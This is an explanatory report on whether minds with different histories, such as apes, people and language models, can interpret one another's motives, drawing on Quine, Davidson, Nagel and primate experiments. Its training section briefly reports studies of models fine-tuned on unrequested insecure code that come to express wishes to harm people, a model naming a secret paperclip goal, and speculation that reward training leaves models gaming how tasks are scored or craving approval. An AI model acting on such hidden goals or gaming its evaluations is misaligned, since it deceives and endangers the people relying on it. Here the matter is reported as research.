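# Can minds with different histories understand each other's motives? People, other species and advanced machines

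## What is being asked, and the terms needed

People explain one another's behaviour by motives. When a neighbour carries an umbrella on a dry morning, people assume she expects rain and wants to stay dry. Philosophers have long asked whether such explanations still work when two minds have little in common. Comparative psychologists, who compare the minds of different species, ask this about animals, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now ask it about machines that converse, plan and act.

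This report asks whether a machine more capable than people could work out why people act as they do, and whether one species could work out the goals of another with far more advanced technology. Nobody has met such a species from elsewhere, so discussions of the technological gap usually rely on the example of animals that humans study. The same animals often serve as a model of people's own prospects, since people might one day be to an advanced AI what a chimpanzee is to the zoologist who watches it. That comparison combines several different things, and a few terms help to distinguish them.

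An *interpreter* is a mind that tries to work out motives, and a *subject* is the mind that has them. A *motive* is what a subject is trying to bring about, together with its reason for doing so. The neighbour is trying to stay dry, and her reason may be a job interview at ten. An interpreter can get the goal right and miss the reason. People can ascribe a motive to a machine without supposing that it feels anything. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, uses a rough definition of agency that leaves out feeling. Under this definition, an agent has preferences about future states, reasons about the consequences of its actions, and behaves in ways that bring about the states it prefers. A coding assistant that searches through a program's files to finish a user's request appears to fit the definition.

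*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to others and to use them to predict behaviour. In 1978, the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have one. Povinelli (2001) recounts in *The Minds of Humans and Apes* that they chose the word "theory" because nobody observes mental states directly and inferences about them yield predictions. Povinelli gives the example of a four-year-old who sees someone lift the lid of a box and look in. The child concludes that this person knows what is in the box, but does not conclude the same about someone who only touches it. Three-year-olds seem oblivious to the difference.

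*Behaviour reading*, by contrast, means predicting what a subject will do from visible cues and learned regularities, without attributing any mental state to it. For example, predatory birds are less likely to eat butterflies with eye-like spots on their wings. A bird that veers away is responding to a cue, and few people would say the bird thinks it has been seen.

An interpreter with either ability may be more or less capable than its subject, and the subject may be an animal or a machine, which gives four cases.

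| | The subject is an animal (humans included) | The subject is a machine |
|---|---|---|
| **The interpreter is more capable** | A zoologist explains a chimpanzee; an advanced machine explains a person | An engineer explains a robot vacuum cleaner |
| **The interpreter is less capable** | A chimpanzee watches a zoologist; people study a species with far better technology | People try to explain a machine more capable than themselves |

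"More capable" is a simplification, because capability varies by task. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while Marks and colleagues list models that rank 9.11 above 9.9 or miscount the letter r in "strawberry". A person facing such a system is in the upper row for some tasks and in the lower row for others. The capabilities that matter for reading motives are those that let the subject pursue goals, or hold reasons, that the interpreter cannot formulate.

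### Three things that "understanding" can mean

To understand a subject's motive can mean to predict what the subject does, to name its goal, or to know what it is like to have that goal. An imagined case shows the difference. A field researcher spends her days with a group of wild chimpanzees. She sits a few metres away, writing in a notebook, and follows when the group moves on. One of the chimpanzees has watched her for months and can predict that she will follow the group, stop when the group stops, and not take the fruit.

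Her goal is to record which animals groom which, and her reason is that she wants to find out whether grooming partners later take each other's side in fights. To name that goal an interpreter needs the idea of a record, of a question that observations can settle, and of absent people who will read the result. The chimpanzee in the example has none of these. More months of watching would sharpen its predictions without bringing it any closer to her reason, because the correct answer is missing from the answers that it could consider. (How much real apes grasp about people is a matter that experimenters have disputed since 1978; the example simply stipulates an ape that predicts and goes no further.)

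The chimpanzee's missing concept makes no difference on an ordinary day, but it matters when circumstances change. Suppose the researcher has enough data on this group and one morning walks past it to sit with a neighbouring group. A colleague who knew her goal could have predicted this, while an observer who relied on her habits would have expected her to stay. Knowing someone's goal is therefore most useful in situations that their past behaviour does not cover.

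A goal can also serve a further goal, so an interpreter may identify one correctly and still miss the reason for it. If the chimpanzee thought she was trying to stay near the group, it would be right, but this would leave out that she stays near to take notes, and that she takes notes to answer the question about fights.

Knowing what it is like to have a goal is separate again. The biologist Kevin Omland describes how receptors in the platypus's bill detect the electricity of prey in the mud. A zoologist can say what the platypus is after and predict where it will hunt, yet have no idea what the search is like for it, if it is like anything. The reverse is also possible. The chimpanzee may well know from its own life what close, patient watching is like, though it could never say what the researcher is watching for.

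The debate over whether machines understand anything has a similar division. Keller and Eisenmann report a 2026 framework by Huili Chen and colleagues. On its *ability-based* accounts, a machine understands if it behaves satisfactorily and succeeds on tests; on its *model-based* accounts, it must also have adequate internal representations of the world. The chimpanzee would count as understanding the researcher's movements on an ability-based account, but not as understanding her purposes on a model-based one. If someone asks whether one mind "can understand" another without specifying which achievement they mean, yes and no are both correct answers.

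### Why no species is "less evolved"

Any two living species descend from a common ancestor, and the lineages that lead from that ancestor to each of them are exactly the same age. This is as true of humans and rainbow trout as of humans and chimpanzees, so the chimpanzee's failure cannot be explained by saying that it is less evolved than the researcher. The idea that species form a ladder goes back at least to Aristotle, and it survived the arrival of evolutionary theory. When Ernst Haeckel drew one of the first trees of life in 1866, he put "Man" at the top. *Understanding Evolutionary Trees* (2008), a guide for students and teachers, lists the ladder as the first of ten common misreadings. Biologists call a feature "primitive" if it resembles the ancestor's and "derived" if it has changed since, but every species has a mixture of both, so the words do not apply to whole organisms.

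Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that was neither human nor chimpanzee, and both lineages have changed since they split. Genetic comparisons in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* date the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. *Comparable Number of Genes Having Experienced Positive Selection among Great Ape Species* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared 14,397 genes across six primates, looking for signs of positive selection, the process by which advantageous variants spread. It found 39 genes with these signs on the human branch and 40 on the chimpanzee branch. A 2007 study that used older genome data had counted 154 and 233. The totals depend heavily on the data and filters, but neither study found more of these genes on the human branch. The counts are evidence that chimpanzees also kept evolving after the split, but they don't measure each gene's importance,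 so they can't show how much either lineage's mind has changed.

The remaining differences are in technology, culture and particular capacities. Capacities do not line up on one scale either. Omland observes that an echidna would easily beat any human at foraging in a termite mound. Povinelli proposes that humans evolved a specialised ability to reason about mental states, integrated into older neural systems that they share with other apes, whereas Charles Darwin saw only a difference of degree. Other researchers dispute Povinelli's hypothesis, and it may be wrong, but it is the right kind of claim because it is about a specific capacity and does not rely on rank.

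The distinction matters for the question about a technologically superior species. A farmer from 1700 who watched a radio astronomer at work would be as lost as the chimpanzee in the forest, but after some lessons about radio waves he could say what the astronomer was doing and why. Teaching can overcome enormous differences in technology and culture, but it may not overcome a difference in capacity. A species whose technology far exceeds ours might differ from us as the astronomer differs from the farmer, or as the researcher differs from the chimpanzee, and we could not tell which from its technology alone.

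### Shared history and equal capability

An interpreter's most obvious resource is its own mind. George Romanes, a follower of Darwin, made this into a method in 1882. He started from what he knew of his own mental operations and the actions they prompted, and inferred by analogy the operations behind other creatures' actions. The method should work best where interpreter and subject share a history, though Povinelli gives a reason for caution even there. Children aged three and five show broadly similar emotions and behaviour but understand minds quite differently.

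Minds that share a history need not be equally capable. Apes share much of their ancestry with humans, along with much of the body and many of the emotions. They make and use tools but have no technology comparable to ours. Language models, the neural networks behind AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, share no ancestry with anyone. They learn from human writing, including field researchers' published explanations of why they follow apes, which no chimpanzee has ever had access to. A species from another planet would presumably have neither shared ancestry with humans nor access to human writing.

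In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy contrasts the pressures that formed animal minds with those that formed language models. Natural selection gave animals fear, anger, and drives for self-preservation, status and power, and life in groups gave them an interest in allies and enemies. Language models first learn to imitate human text, and are then rewarded for solving tasks and selected for what users like. He calls them humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, though a muddled one because they have absorbed so much that humans made. The essay is opinion and contains no measurements, but it identifies the process that produced a language model as the place to look for anything like a motive in it.

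### How a language model is trained

A language model is a neural network, in effect a huge mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Developers first cut text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *pre-training*, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is therefore much larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. The program shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, then repeats this with more text. Training on trillions of tokens produces a *base model*. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that a base model continues text and does not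 follow instructions.

*Post-training* turns the network into an assistant. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the network continues to predict tokens, but now on selected dialogues in which an assistant answers a user well. This stage uses far less data than pre-training. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives the example of 0.6 billion tokens against 4 trillion. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* usually comes next. People compare answers and mark the better ones, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Many recent models are trained further to write out a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning that precedes the answer.

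Language models begin to represent motives during pre-training. Marks and colleagues give the example of a base model completing a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, for a reference, and David, who secretly wants the same job, writes her a lukewarm one. To continue the story well, the network has to represent what both of them want and believe. At this stage the motives belong to the characters, much as they do in a novelist's head. According to the persona selection model, post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose goals and preferences largely determine how the finished system behaves.

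In one demonstration, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about a goal it had to keep secret, and let it finish the sentence. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories of AI takeover. The researchers think it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips; the model was most likely playing a familiar character. This is evidence about where a stated goal comes from, but only weak evidence about what the system would pursue if left to act.

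In fine-tuning experiments, models trained to slip insecure code into answers to simple programming requests begin to express a wish to harm people, even on topics unrelated to code. The effect disappears if the requests in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is essentially the same in both cases, but only unrequested sabotage suggests a malicious author, and the model seems to generalise from the kind of person who would write such code unasked. Evidence from inside the networks supports this interpretation, though Marks and colleagues admit that it may be biased. Current methods may detect features carried over from pre-training more easily than features that arise later, which would lead researchers to find inherited features too often.

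Motives could also arise from reinforcement learning, and here human characters may be a poorer guide. Karpathy suspects that rewarding a model for solving tasks leaves it with an urge to guess how each task is scored, and that selecting it by user approval leaves it with a craving for approval. Keller and Eisenmann draw an analogy with evolution, whose objectives amount to little more than survival and reproduction but have produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. A simple training objective could likewise produce intermediate goals that nobody specified. Marks and colleagues leave open whether an AI assistant has any source of agency outside the Assistant character, and Anthropic's *assistant axis* admits that even the people who shape that character do not fully know who it is. Since the 1990s, people have disagreed about how foreign the motives of advanced AI will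 be. If those motives come mostly from the characters in human writing, people who try to read them start with a large advantage over the chimpanzee in the forest, but they might not have that advantage with goals formed under reward alone.

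## 1953 to 1974: whether a wholly foreign mind can be interpreted

The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953, two years after his death, that "if a lion could talk we wouldn't be able to understand it." His lion is a harder case than a language model, which has at least learned from human writing. Commentators fall into two main camps over what he meant.

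Some philosophers take the remark to be about language. Schroeder (2018), in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, reports that Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker think the life a lion can lead is too different from ours for any noise it made to count as speech. They see a talking lion in a fairy tale as really a human being in the shape of a lion. Hanjo Glock accepts that lions might have a complex language of growls and roars, but thinks people could never learn it because lions' behaviour and way of life are so alien.

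Schroeder himself thinks the remark is about the lion rather than its language, because Wittgenstein wrote that we could not understand *him* and elsewhere denied that noises we could never learn to understand would be a language at all. An early draft adds that a certain kind of behaviour makes the lion an enigma to us. A later manuscript continues that even if someone expressed everything "within him", we wouldn't necessarily understand him. Wittgenstein was rejecting the idea that to understand someone is to see what is going on inside them. Schroeder's example is a male lion that takes over a pride and kills the cubs its predecessor fathered. If the lion announced that it was about to kill them, the killing would seem just as strange.

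The drafts make Schroeder's reading the more convincing one and show that Wittgenstein's point extended to people. A traveller may master the language of a strange country and still not understand its inhabitants. Wittgenstein's private example was Englishwomen. The traveller might even learn to predict the inhabitants' reactions without being able to "follow" them. Schroeder illustrates this with a Monty Python sketch in which a bed salesman puts a bag over his head whenever anyone says "mattress". His customers can soon predict this, but they can't imagine doing the same. To follow someone in this sense, an interpreter has to share some of their tastes and moral attitudes.

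Naming a motive demands less. A lioness who loses her cubs is soon ready to mate again, so a new male who kills them can father his own. Zoologists use this to explain why natural selection favoured killing cubs, but it does not show that the lion has that aim. If a lion could talk and said that it wanted cubs of its own, however, its listeners would know its motive, even if they found it appalling. On Schroeder's reading of Wittgenstein, then, people could still understand a lion's motives. The language reading is a bigger problem for an interpreter, and it raises the question of how much anyone could work out about a completely unknown language, which Wittgenstein's remark does not answer.

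### Quine's field linguist

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine took up that question in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who meets a speaker of an unknown language and must work from the speaker's behaviour and surroundings, without a dictionary or bilingual helper. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the case. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess, because that is what she would have said herself. Once she has worked out his words for yes and no, she points to a rabbit of another colour and asks "Gavagai?", and he says yes. She asks again when an owl is present, and he says no.

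After enough trials, she concludes that whatever prompts him to accept "Gavagai" also prompts her to accept "Lo, a rabbit". Quine calls the set of stimulations that prompt a speaker to accept or reject a sentence its *stimulus meaning*. The two sentences have the same stimulus meaning, but Quine argues that this doesn't establish that "gavagai" means "rabbit".

A second linguist suspects that these people recognise only parts of things, not whole objects, so he writes "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part". Every trial that supports his colleague supports him equally, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an attached ear. "Rabbit time-slice", meaning a brief stage in a rabbit's history, would pass the same trials. The linguists could point to the ear and then the foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But to ask this, they must first translate the speaker's word for "same",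 and the second linguist can translate it as "part of the same animal as". Each linguist can accommodate any answer by adjusting the translation of some other word.

Rawling compares this with a familiar problem in science, that many theories can fit the same observations. When two physical theories do, one of them may still be true, but Quine held that there is no fact about which translation is correct. He believed that physical facts settle all facts, and that the only physical facts relevant to meaning are the speaker's dispositions to behave. Those dispositions fit both translations, so nothing could make one of them right. Noam Chomsky objected in the late 1960s that evidence fails to settle which theory is true in linguistics just as it does in physics, and that Quine had given no good reason to treat the two differently. One can also accept Quine's rabbit example and still think that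 facts about the speaker's brain, which are physical too, might favour one translation.

The rabbit case poses little problem for someone interpreting motives. If the speaker picks up a spear and runs after the animal, both linguists will say that he wants to eat it. Quine's rival translations never lead to different predictions about behaviour, whereas the chimpanzee's mistake about the field researcher led to a wrong prediction on the morning she changed groups. Quine thought the problem also affected whole sentences about matters far from observation, where rival translations might give a speaker quite different beliefs about, say, the gods. That would matter for motives, but he never worked out a convincing example.

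The linguist's method also relies on her and the speaker perceiving things in similar ways. She guesses "rabbit" because she noticed a rabbit, and she assumes that the light affected his eyes much as it affected hers. If a speaker had no eyes and found its way by echo, their stimulations would have little in common, and she would have no stimulus meanings to match.

### Davidson's radical interpretation

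Donald Davidson, Quine's most famous student, kept the unknown speaker but changed the linguist's task from translation to interpretation. Rawling explains the difference by pointing out that someone might know that a French sentence translates a German one without understanding either. Davidson wanted to know what would enable a person to understand another's speech. Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, summarises his answer as a theory that gives the conditions under which the speaker's sentences are true. The evidence for this theory is which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances.

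Davidson described the method in *Radical Interpretation* (1973). In his example, a speaker named Kurt says "Es regnet". The interpreter can't start from what Kurt believes or intends, or from what his words mean, because those are what she is trying to find out. But Davidson thinks she can start from the fact that Kurt holds the sentence true, since she can often tell that a person sincerely accepts a sentence before she knows what it means.

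1. She looks for the words that do the work of "not", "and" and "all", so that she can fit Kurt's sentences into the patterns of formal logic. This lets her derive truth conditions for an endless number of sentences from a finite vocabulary.
2. She turns to sentences that Kurt accepts at some times and rejects at others. She notes that he and his neighbours hold "Es regnet" true mostly when it is raining near them.
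3. She proposes a truth condition: "Es regnet", as uttered by Kurt at a given time, is true if and only if it is raining near Kurt at that time.
4. She extends the theory to sentences whose truth does not vary with the occasion, such as the German for "snow is white".
5. She revises it when exceptions accumulate. If she had guessed that "Es regnet" meant that it was sunny, she would soon find people accepting it under dark clouds.

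In the 1930s, the logician Alfred Tarski had shown how to define truth for a formal language by assuming that one could already translate its sentences. Davidson's procedure was new because it took the notion of truth for granted and used it to arrive at meaning. He also tied sentences to circumstances such as rain rather than to the stimulation of anyone's eyes, so the method could in principle work on a speaker with unfamiliar senses, as long as the speaker talked about a world that the interpreter could observe.

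Whether Kurt accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what he believes. If he accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining, the sentence may mean that it is raining and he may believe that it is, or it may mean that it is sunny and he may be badly mistaken about the weather. The interpreter observes only that he accepts the sentence, and has to work out both its meaning and his belief. She does this by applying the *principle of charity*: she assumes that Kurt is right about most things, by her own standards, and works out what his sentences would then have to mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides this into a principle of coherence, which says that the subject's beliefs should fit together, and a principle of correspondence, which says that they should mostly match the world around the subject.

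In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) imagines that you and a friend see a ketch sail by, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both types of boat have two masts and differ mainly in the position of the smaller one. Your friend may use "yawl" as you do and have misjudged where that mast is, or he may use "yawl" for the boats you call ketches and have made no mistake. If the boat is close and his eyesight is good, the second explanation is more plausible, because it doesn't attribute to him an error that would be hard to explain.

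More evidence could strengthen or overturn this judgement. If he also says "yawl" when a real yawl passes, his word may cover both types. If he looks through binoculars and corrects himself, he had misjudged the boat. What he means by the word also affects how you understand his motives. If he says he is saving up to buy a yawl, you don't know which boat he wants until you have settled what he means by the word, however often you have watched him put money aside.

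Davidson says charity, which here does not mean kindness, is "not an option" but a requirement, because an interpreter who assumed nothing about the speaker's beliefs could not begin. The interpreter can still disagree with the speaker, but she can recognise that Kurt is wrong about one cloud only if she already understands most of what he says about the weather.

### Could a scheme of thought be untranslatable?

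If interpretation has to begin from agreement, we could not interpret a mind that agreed with us about nothing. Davidson went further and argued that we can't make sense of the idea of such a mind, at least if it is supposed to think and speak. He was attacking the popular notion of a *conceptual scheme*, a system of categories through which a person, a culture or a period views the world. People who believe in radically different schemes tend to undermine their own claim when they give examples. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that the metaphysics built into Hopi was too alien to match up with English, but he explained in English what sample Hopi sentences said. The historian Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists on either side of a scientific revolution live in different worlds, but he described the older world well in modern terms.

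Davidson's argument has these premises:

- Conceptual schemes go with languages, and people who speak different languages share a scheme if it is possible to translate one language into the other.
- A wholly foreign scheme would therefore be a language of which we could translate no significant part.
- To recognise it as a language anyway, we would need a test other than translation. Philosophers have suggested that a language *organises* the world or experience, or that it *fits* the evidence of the senses.
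- Only a collection of things can be organised. One can tidy the shoes and shirts in a closet, but not the closet itself apart from what is in it. A language that organised events such as losing a button or hearing an oboe would have to pick out those events much as ours does, so it would be very like our own.
- For a theory to fit all possible sensory evidence is just for it to be true. A foreign scheme would then be "largely true but not translatable".
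- We do not understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation.

If all of these premises hold, the description "largely true but not translatable" has no clear meaning, and neither does the idea of a wholly foreign scheme. The conclusion depends on the last premise, because without it someone could still coherently believe that another species might have a large body of true theory that we could never translate.

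Davidson defends the premise with Tarski's condition for any satisfactory theory of truth. The theory must yield, for every sentence of the language it covers, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white". The right-hand side translates the German sentence into the language in which the theory is stated. The condition therefore depends on translation, and Davidson thinks it captures our best intuition about how we use the concept of truth.

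The condition seems too weak to support the conclusion. It implies that we could not state a theory of truth for a language that we were unable to translate, but the sentences of that language might be true all the same. When the radio astronomer from the earlier example describes her results, what she says does not become true only when the farmer from 1700 has learned enough to translate it. Davidson could reply that the farmer is able to learn, so her language was translatable all along. That reply is not available for a listener that can't learn. (Thomas Nagel made an objection of this kind in the 1980s, with an imagined case of minds more capable than ours.)

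Davidson considers how we might discover an untranslatable language. Suppose we could translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody could translate Plutonian into English. Enough small differences might add up to a complete barrier. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating Plutonian and not doing something else. If we thought he had told us so, we should wonder whether we had understood his Saturnian. This is a fair point about evidence, but if we had talked with Saturnians for years and found them reliable on everything we could check, their word would be at least some evidence that Plutonians speak.

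Davidson's conclusion has a more modest version. In *Radical Interpretation*, he wrote that if we can't interpret a creature's behaviour as revealing largely consistent and true beliefs, we have no reason to count it as rational or as having beliefs. A commentary on Davidson at The Philosophy Forum applies this to dolphins. They might be rational and have beliefs too different from ours to translate, in which case we would have no grounds to say whether they are rational. This version is easier to defend but gives an interpreter much less reassurance. It implies that we can interpret the minds we recognise, but leaves open how many we would fail to recognise.

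Partial failures of translation matter more for motives, because an interpreter may agree with a subject about almost everything and still miss the motive. Davidson accepts that a language may contain words that nothing in another language matches, and he thinks we can make sense of such gaps because so much around them translates well. But he says no evidence could force us to decide whether a gap reflects a difference in concepts or only in beliefs. The imagined chimpanzee and the field researcher could agree about trees, fruit, rain and who is sitting next to whom, which is most of what either of them deals with all day. The gap would be in the few ideas needed to understand the researcher's reason for being in the forest.

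### Lewis and Grandy

David Lewis, another American philosopher, gave his 1974 paper the same title as Davidson's, *Radical Interpretation*. He thought Davidson had assumed too much at the start, since knowing that Kurt holds a sentence true is already knowing something about his mind. Lewis begins with every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his movements, the state of his brain and the history of what has affected him. The task is to work out from these facts what Karl believes and desires, and what his words mean. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not how a real investigator would discover them.

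Even with complete physical information, Lewis's interpreter needs principles that connect physics with minds. One is a version of charity, which requires the interpreter to attribute to Karl roughly the beliefs we would have if we had his evidence, and roughly the desires we would have if we had lived his life. Another, which Lewis calls the rationalisation principle, requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Other principles concern his language, but because his beliefs and desires have to make sense of everything he does, Lewis's approach has more to offer than Davidson's when the subject doesn't speak. Lewis also disagreed with Quine about how much would remain undetermined. If two very different interpretations both satisfied every constraint perfectly, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. He was confident of this but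 offered no proof. Philosophers have recently applied both his approach and Davidson's to AI systems, about which physical facts are unusually easy to obtain.

Lewis's phrase "what we would believe" reflects an idea that Richard Grandy had proposed a year earlier, in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). Grandy thought that charity sometimes credits people with too many true beliefs. Suppose Paul has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The only man in view with a martini glass is drinking water from it, and he is not a philosopher. The one guest who really has a martini is a philosopher, but he is out of sight in the garden. An interpreter who simply maximised true beliefs would conclude that Paul was talking about the man in the garden and was right. It is far more sensible to suppose that Paul means the man in front of him and is wrong about both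 the drink and the profession, because anyone in his place could have made those mistakes.

Under Grandy's *principle of humanity*, interpreters should therefore attribute to a subject relations between beliefs, desires and the world that are as similar to their own as possible. They attribute the errors they would make in the subject's place, as well as the truths they would notice. Davidson allowed for "explicable error" too, so in ordinary cases the two principles often lead to the same interpretation. Grandy's is clearly the better guide in the party example, because Paul sees what his interpreter would see and makes the same guess she would.

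The same feature makes Grandy's rule least reliable for minds unlike ours. A person in pitch darkness would not notice a moth flying past, so an interpreter who put herself in a bat's place would conclude that the bat had not noticed it either, even as the bat closed in on it. She could correct for this once she knew about the bat's hearing, and Lewis's version already does so because it takes the subject's own evidence into account. Differences in reasoning and in values are harder to correct for. The farmer from 1700 would have no reason to set a huge dish in a field except to collect rain. If he sees the astronomer tilt hers so that the water would run out, he will probably conclude that she is bad at collecting rain. He mistakes her goal, and he attributes an error to her because he would be making one if he tilted the dish himself.

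Charity depends on the interpreter too, because it attributes beliefs that she considers true. If she knows less than the subject, she will sometimes reject the correct interpretation because it makes the subject seem mistaken. But charity starts from the subject's surroundings, which she can study even if the subject is nothing like her. Grandy's rule also relies on her own psychology, so it becomes less reliable as the two minds become less similar.

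### What hunting by echo is like

The best-known argument for a limit on what we can understand about other minds is also about bats. Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, starts from the definition that an organism has conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. He assumes that bats have experience, as other mammals do. Most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar, using the echoes of their rapid, high-pitched shrieks to judge the distance, size, shape, movement and texture of things. Nagel argues that none of our senses works like this, and that we have no reason to think sonar feels like anything we can experience or imagine.

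Nagel thinks we cannot imagine what it is like to be a bat, because our imagination draws its materials from our own experience, and no addition, subtraction or modification of those materials will produce the bat's experience. A person who imagines having webbed arms and poor sight, catching insects in her mouth at dusk and spending the day upside down in an attic learns at most what it would be like for *her* to behave as a bat does.

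Nagel says that we can form a "schematic conception" of a bat's experience from its body and behaviour. We can describe sonar as a form of three-dimensional forward perception, and we can believe that bats feel some version of pain, fear, hunger and lust. But we can't conceive the specific character that each of these has for the bat. In reply to anyone who doubts that such facts could exist, he points out that intelligent bats or Martians would be in the same position if they studied us. They might decide that there was nothing precise that it was like to be human, and we know that they would be wrong.

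In a footnote, Nagel concedes that imagination may take us further than he supposes. Some blind people detect nearby objects by the echoes of clicks or of a tapping cane, and someone who knew what that was like might be able to imagine a bat's sonar roughly. He adds that differences between minds lie on a continuum, and that even other people are only partly accessible to us. He claims that we can conceive of an experience only by taking up the point of view of the creature that has it, so someone who can do this only roughly will have only a rough conception. He also proposes an "objective phenomenology", a set of concepts that would describe the structure of an experience to beings who could not have it. He thinks it could explain a good deal about sight to a person blind from birth, though something would always be left out.

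As with the platypus, an interpreter can usually tell what a bat is trying to get without knowing what the hunt is like for it. A biologist can test whether the bat will attack a decoy that returns a moth's echo, and compare a hungry bat with a well-fed one. Nagel himself grants that bats feel some version of hunger, which partly explains why they hunt. He also accepts that intelligent bats or Martians might learn more about the human brain than we ever will.

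The case is different when the experience is the reason. A woman plays the same record every evening because of how the slow movement sounds to her. A Martian with no sense of hearing could discover that she wants to hear the record, and could predict very accurately when she will play it and which passage she will repeat. But it could not grasp why the sound is worth wanting. If bats ever do something simply because they like how it feels, zoologists could likewise learn to predict the behavior without grasping why the feeling is worth wanting.

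Nagel also believes, more broadly, that there may be facts humans could never represent or comprehend, even if the species lasted forever, because our structure does not allow us to use the concepts required. If he is right, another species might have goals that involve such concepts, and we could not name those goals, just as the chimpanzee could not name the researcher's interest in grooming and fights. Davidson would ask how we could ever tell that a creature had such a goal. Nagel's example of the bat does not settle whether a creature could have one, because people can easily name the goal of catching a moth.

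## Since 1978: what animals understand about people

Quine and Davidson considered human interpreters, but Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked what a chimpanzee named Sarah could work out about a person. Sarah was fourteen, had lived in the laboratory since infancy, and had watched plenty of commercial television. They showed her four thirty-second videotapes of an actor in a cage struggling to get some bananas. The bananas hung overhead in the first tape, lay outside the bars in the second, and lay outside the bars with a box in the way in the third and fourth. In the fourth tape, the box had heavy cement blocks on it.

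The trainer froze each tape near its end, gave Sarah two photographs and left the room so that he couldn't cue her. One photograph showed the actor doing something that would solve his problem, such as stepping onto a box. Sarah put her choice beside the television and rang a bell to call the trainer back. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, where guessing would give about 12. All her errors came on the box with the cement blocks, which she got wrong three times and then right three times. Premack and Woodruff suggest that a chimpanzee is so strong that she may not see why anyone would unload a box before moving it. If so, Sarah assumed the actor was as strong as she was, which is the kind of mistake that Grandy's principle of humanity can lead to.

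Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah attributed two mental states to the actor, wanting the bananas and knowing how to get them, but they admitted that this test couldn't establish it. She could not have succeeded by matching objects, because the same objects appeared in every scene. But she had climbed on and reached for things all her life, so she may have picked whatever completed a familiar sequence. Or she may have picked what she would have done herself, which requires her to recognize what the actor wanted but not what he knew. Her trouble with the cement blocks fits that last explanation rather well.

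In a second set of tapes, the actor tried to escape from a locked cage, shivered beside a broken heater, or tried to play an unplugged phonograph. Sarah again chose the right photographs, such as a key for the lock. These goals go beyond food, but any animal that lives behind a locked door also sees keys and locks together. Call and Tomasello recalled thirty years later, in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, that critics soon argued her success might be an artefact of the experiment.

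The philosopher Daniel Dennett was among the first to respond. He demanded that a test be new to the animal, because in a familiar situation past rewards could have taught it the right response (summarised in Tauzin, 2025, *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*). Dennett also saw why mistaken beliefs are useful for testing. Small children at a Punch and Judy show squeal when Punch gets ready to throw a box over a cliff, because they know that Judy has climbed out and that Punch thinks she is still inside. An interpreter can often predict what someone will do from the facts alone if that person's belief is true, but the facts give the wrong prediction if it is false. Psychologists built the *false-belief test* on this idea, to examine whether an interpreter expects a subject to act on a belief that the interpreter knows to be wrong.

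### A bucket over the head

For the next twenty years, the results with apes were mostly discouraging. In the best-known experiments, which Povinelli and Timothy Eddy published in 1996, seven young chimpanzees begged for food from people they knew. The chimpanzees had already handled buckets, blindfolds and cardboard screens, so they could have learned that these objects block the view. Then they faced two people, only one of whom could see them. For example, one person might wear a bucket over her head while the other held a bucket on her shoulder. The chimpanzees begged about equally from the person who could see them and the one who couldn't.

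Tomasello and Call concluded in a 1997 book that apes use past experience to predict what others will do, without understanding the goals, perceptions or beliefs behind it. *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (Heyes, 1998) surveyed the experiments and found no substantial progress since Premack and Woodruff.

The test was part of the problem. In 2004, Juliane Kaminski and colleagues ran a similar begging task in which the person's body faced the animal, so she could hand over food. Their chimpanzees were much more sensitive to whether she was attending. Gretscher, Tempelmann and colleagues (2017), in *Prelinguistic human infants and great apes show different communicative strategies*, also found that apes, like twenty-month-old human infants, adapt their requests to the experimenter's attention and the location of the reward. In *Bonobos modify communication signals according to recipient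 familiarity*, Genty, Neumann and Zuberbühler (2015) found that when a request failed, bonobos tended to repeat signals that had worked before if they knew the person, and to try new ones on a stranger.

### Rivals, and people who refuse

Experimenters got more positive results when they stopped asking apes to cooperate and let them compete. Brian Hare and colleagues (2006) put a human rival in a glass booth with food on either side. An opaque barrier blocked the rival's view of one side, and the chimpanzees preferred to approach the food on that side. They did this from the first trials, so they could not have learned it during the experiment, which matters for Dennett's demand.

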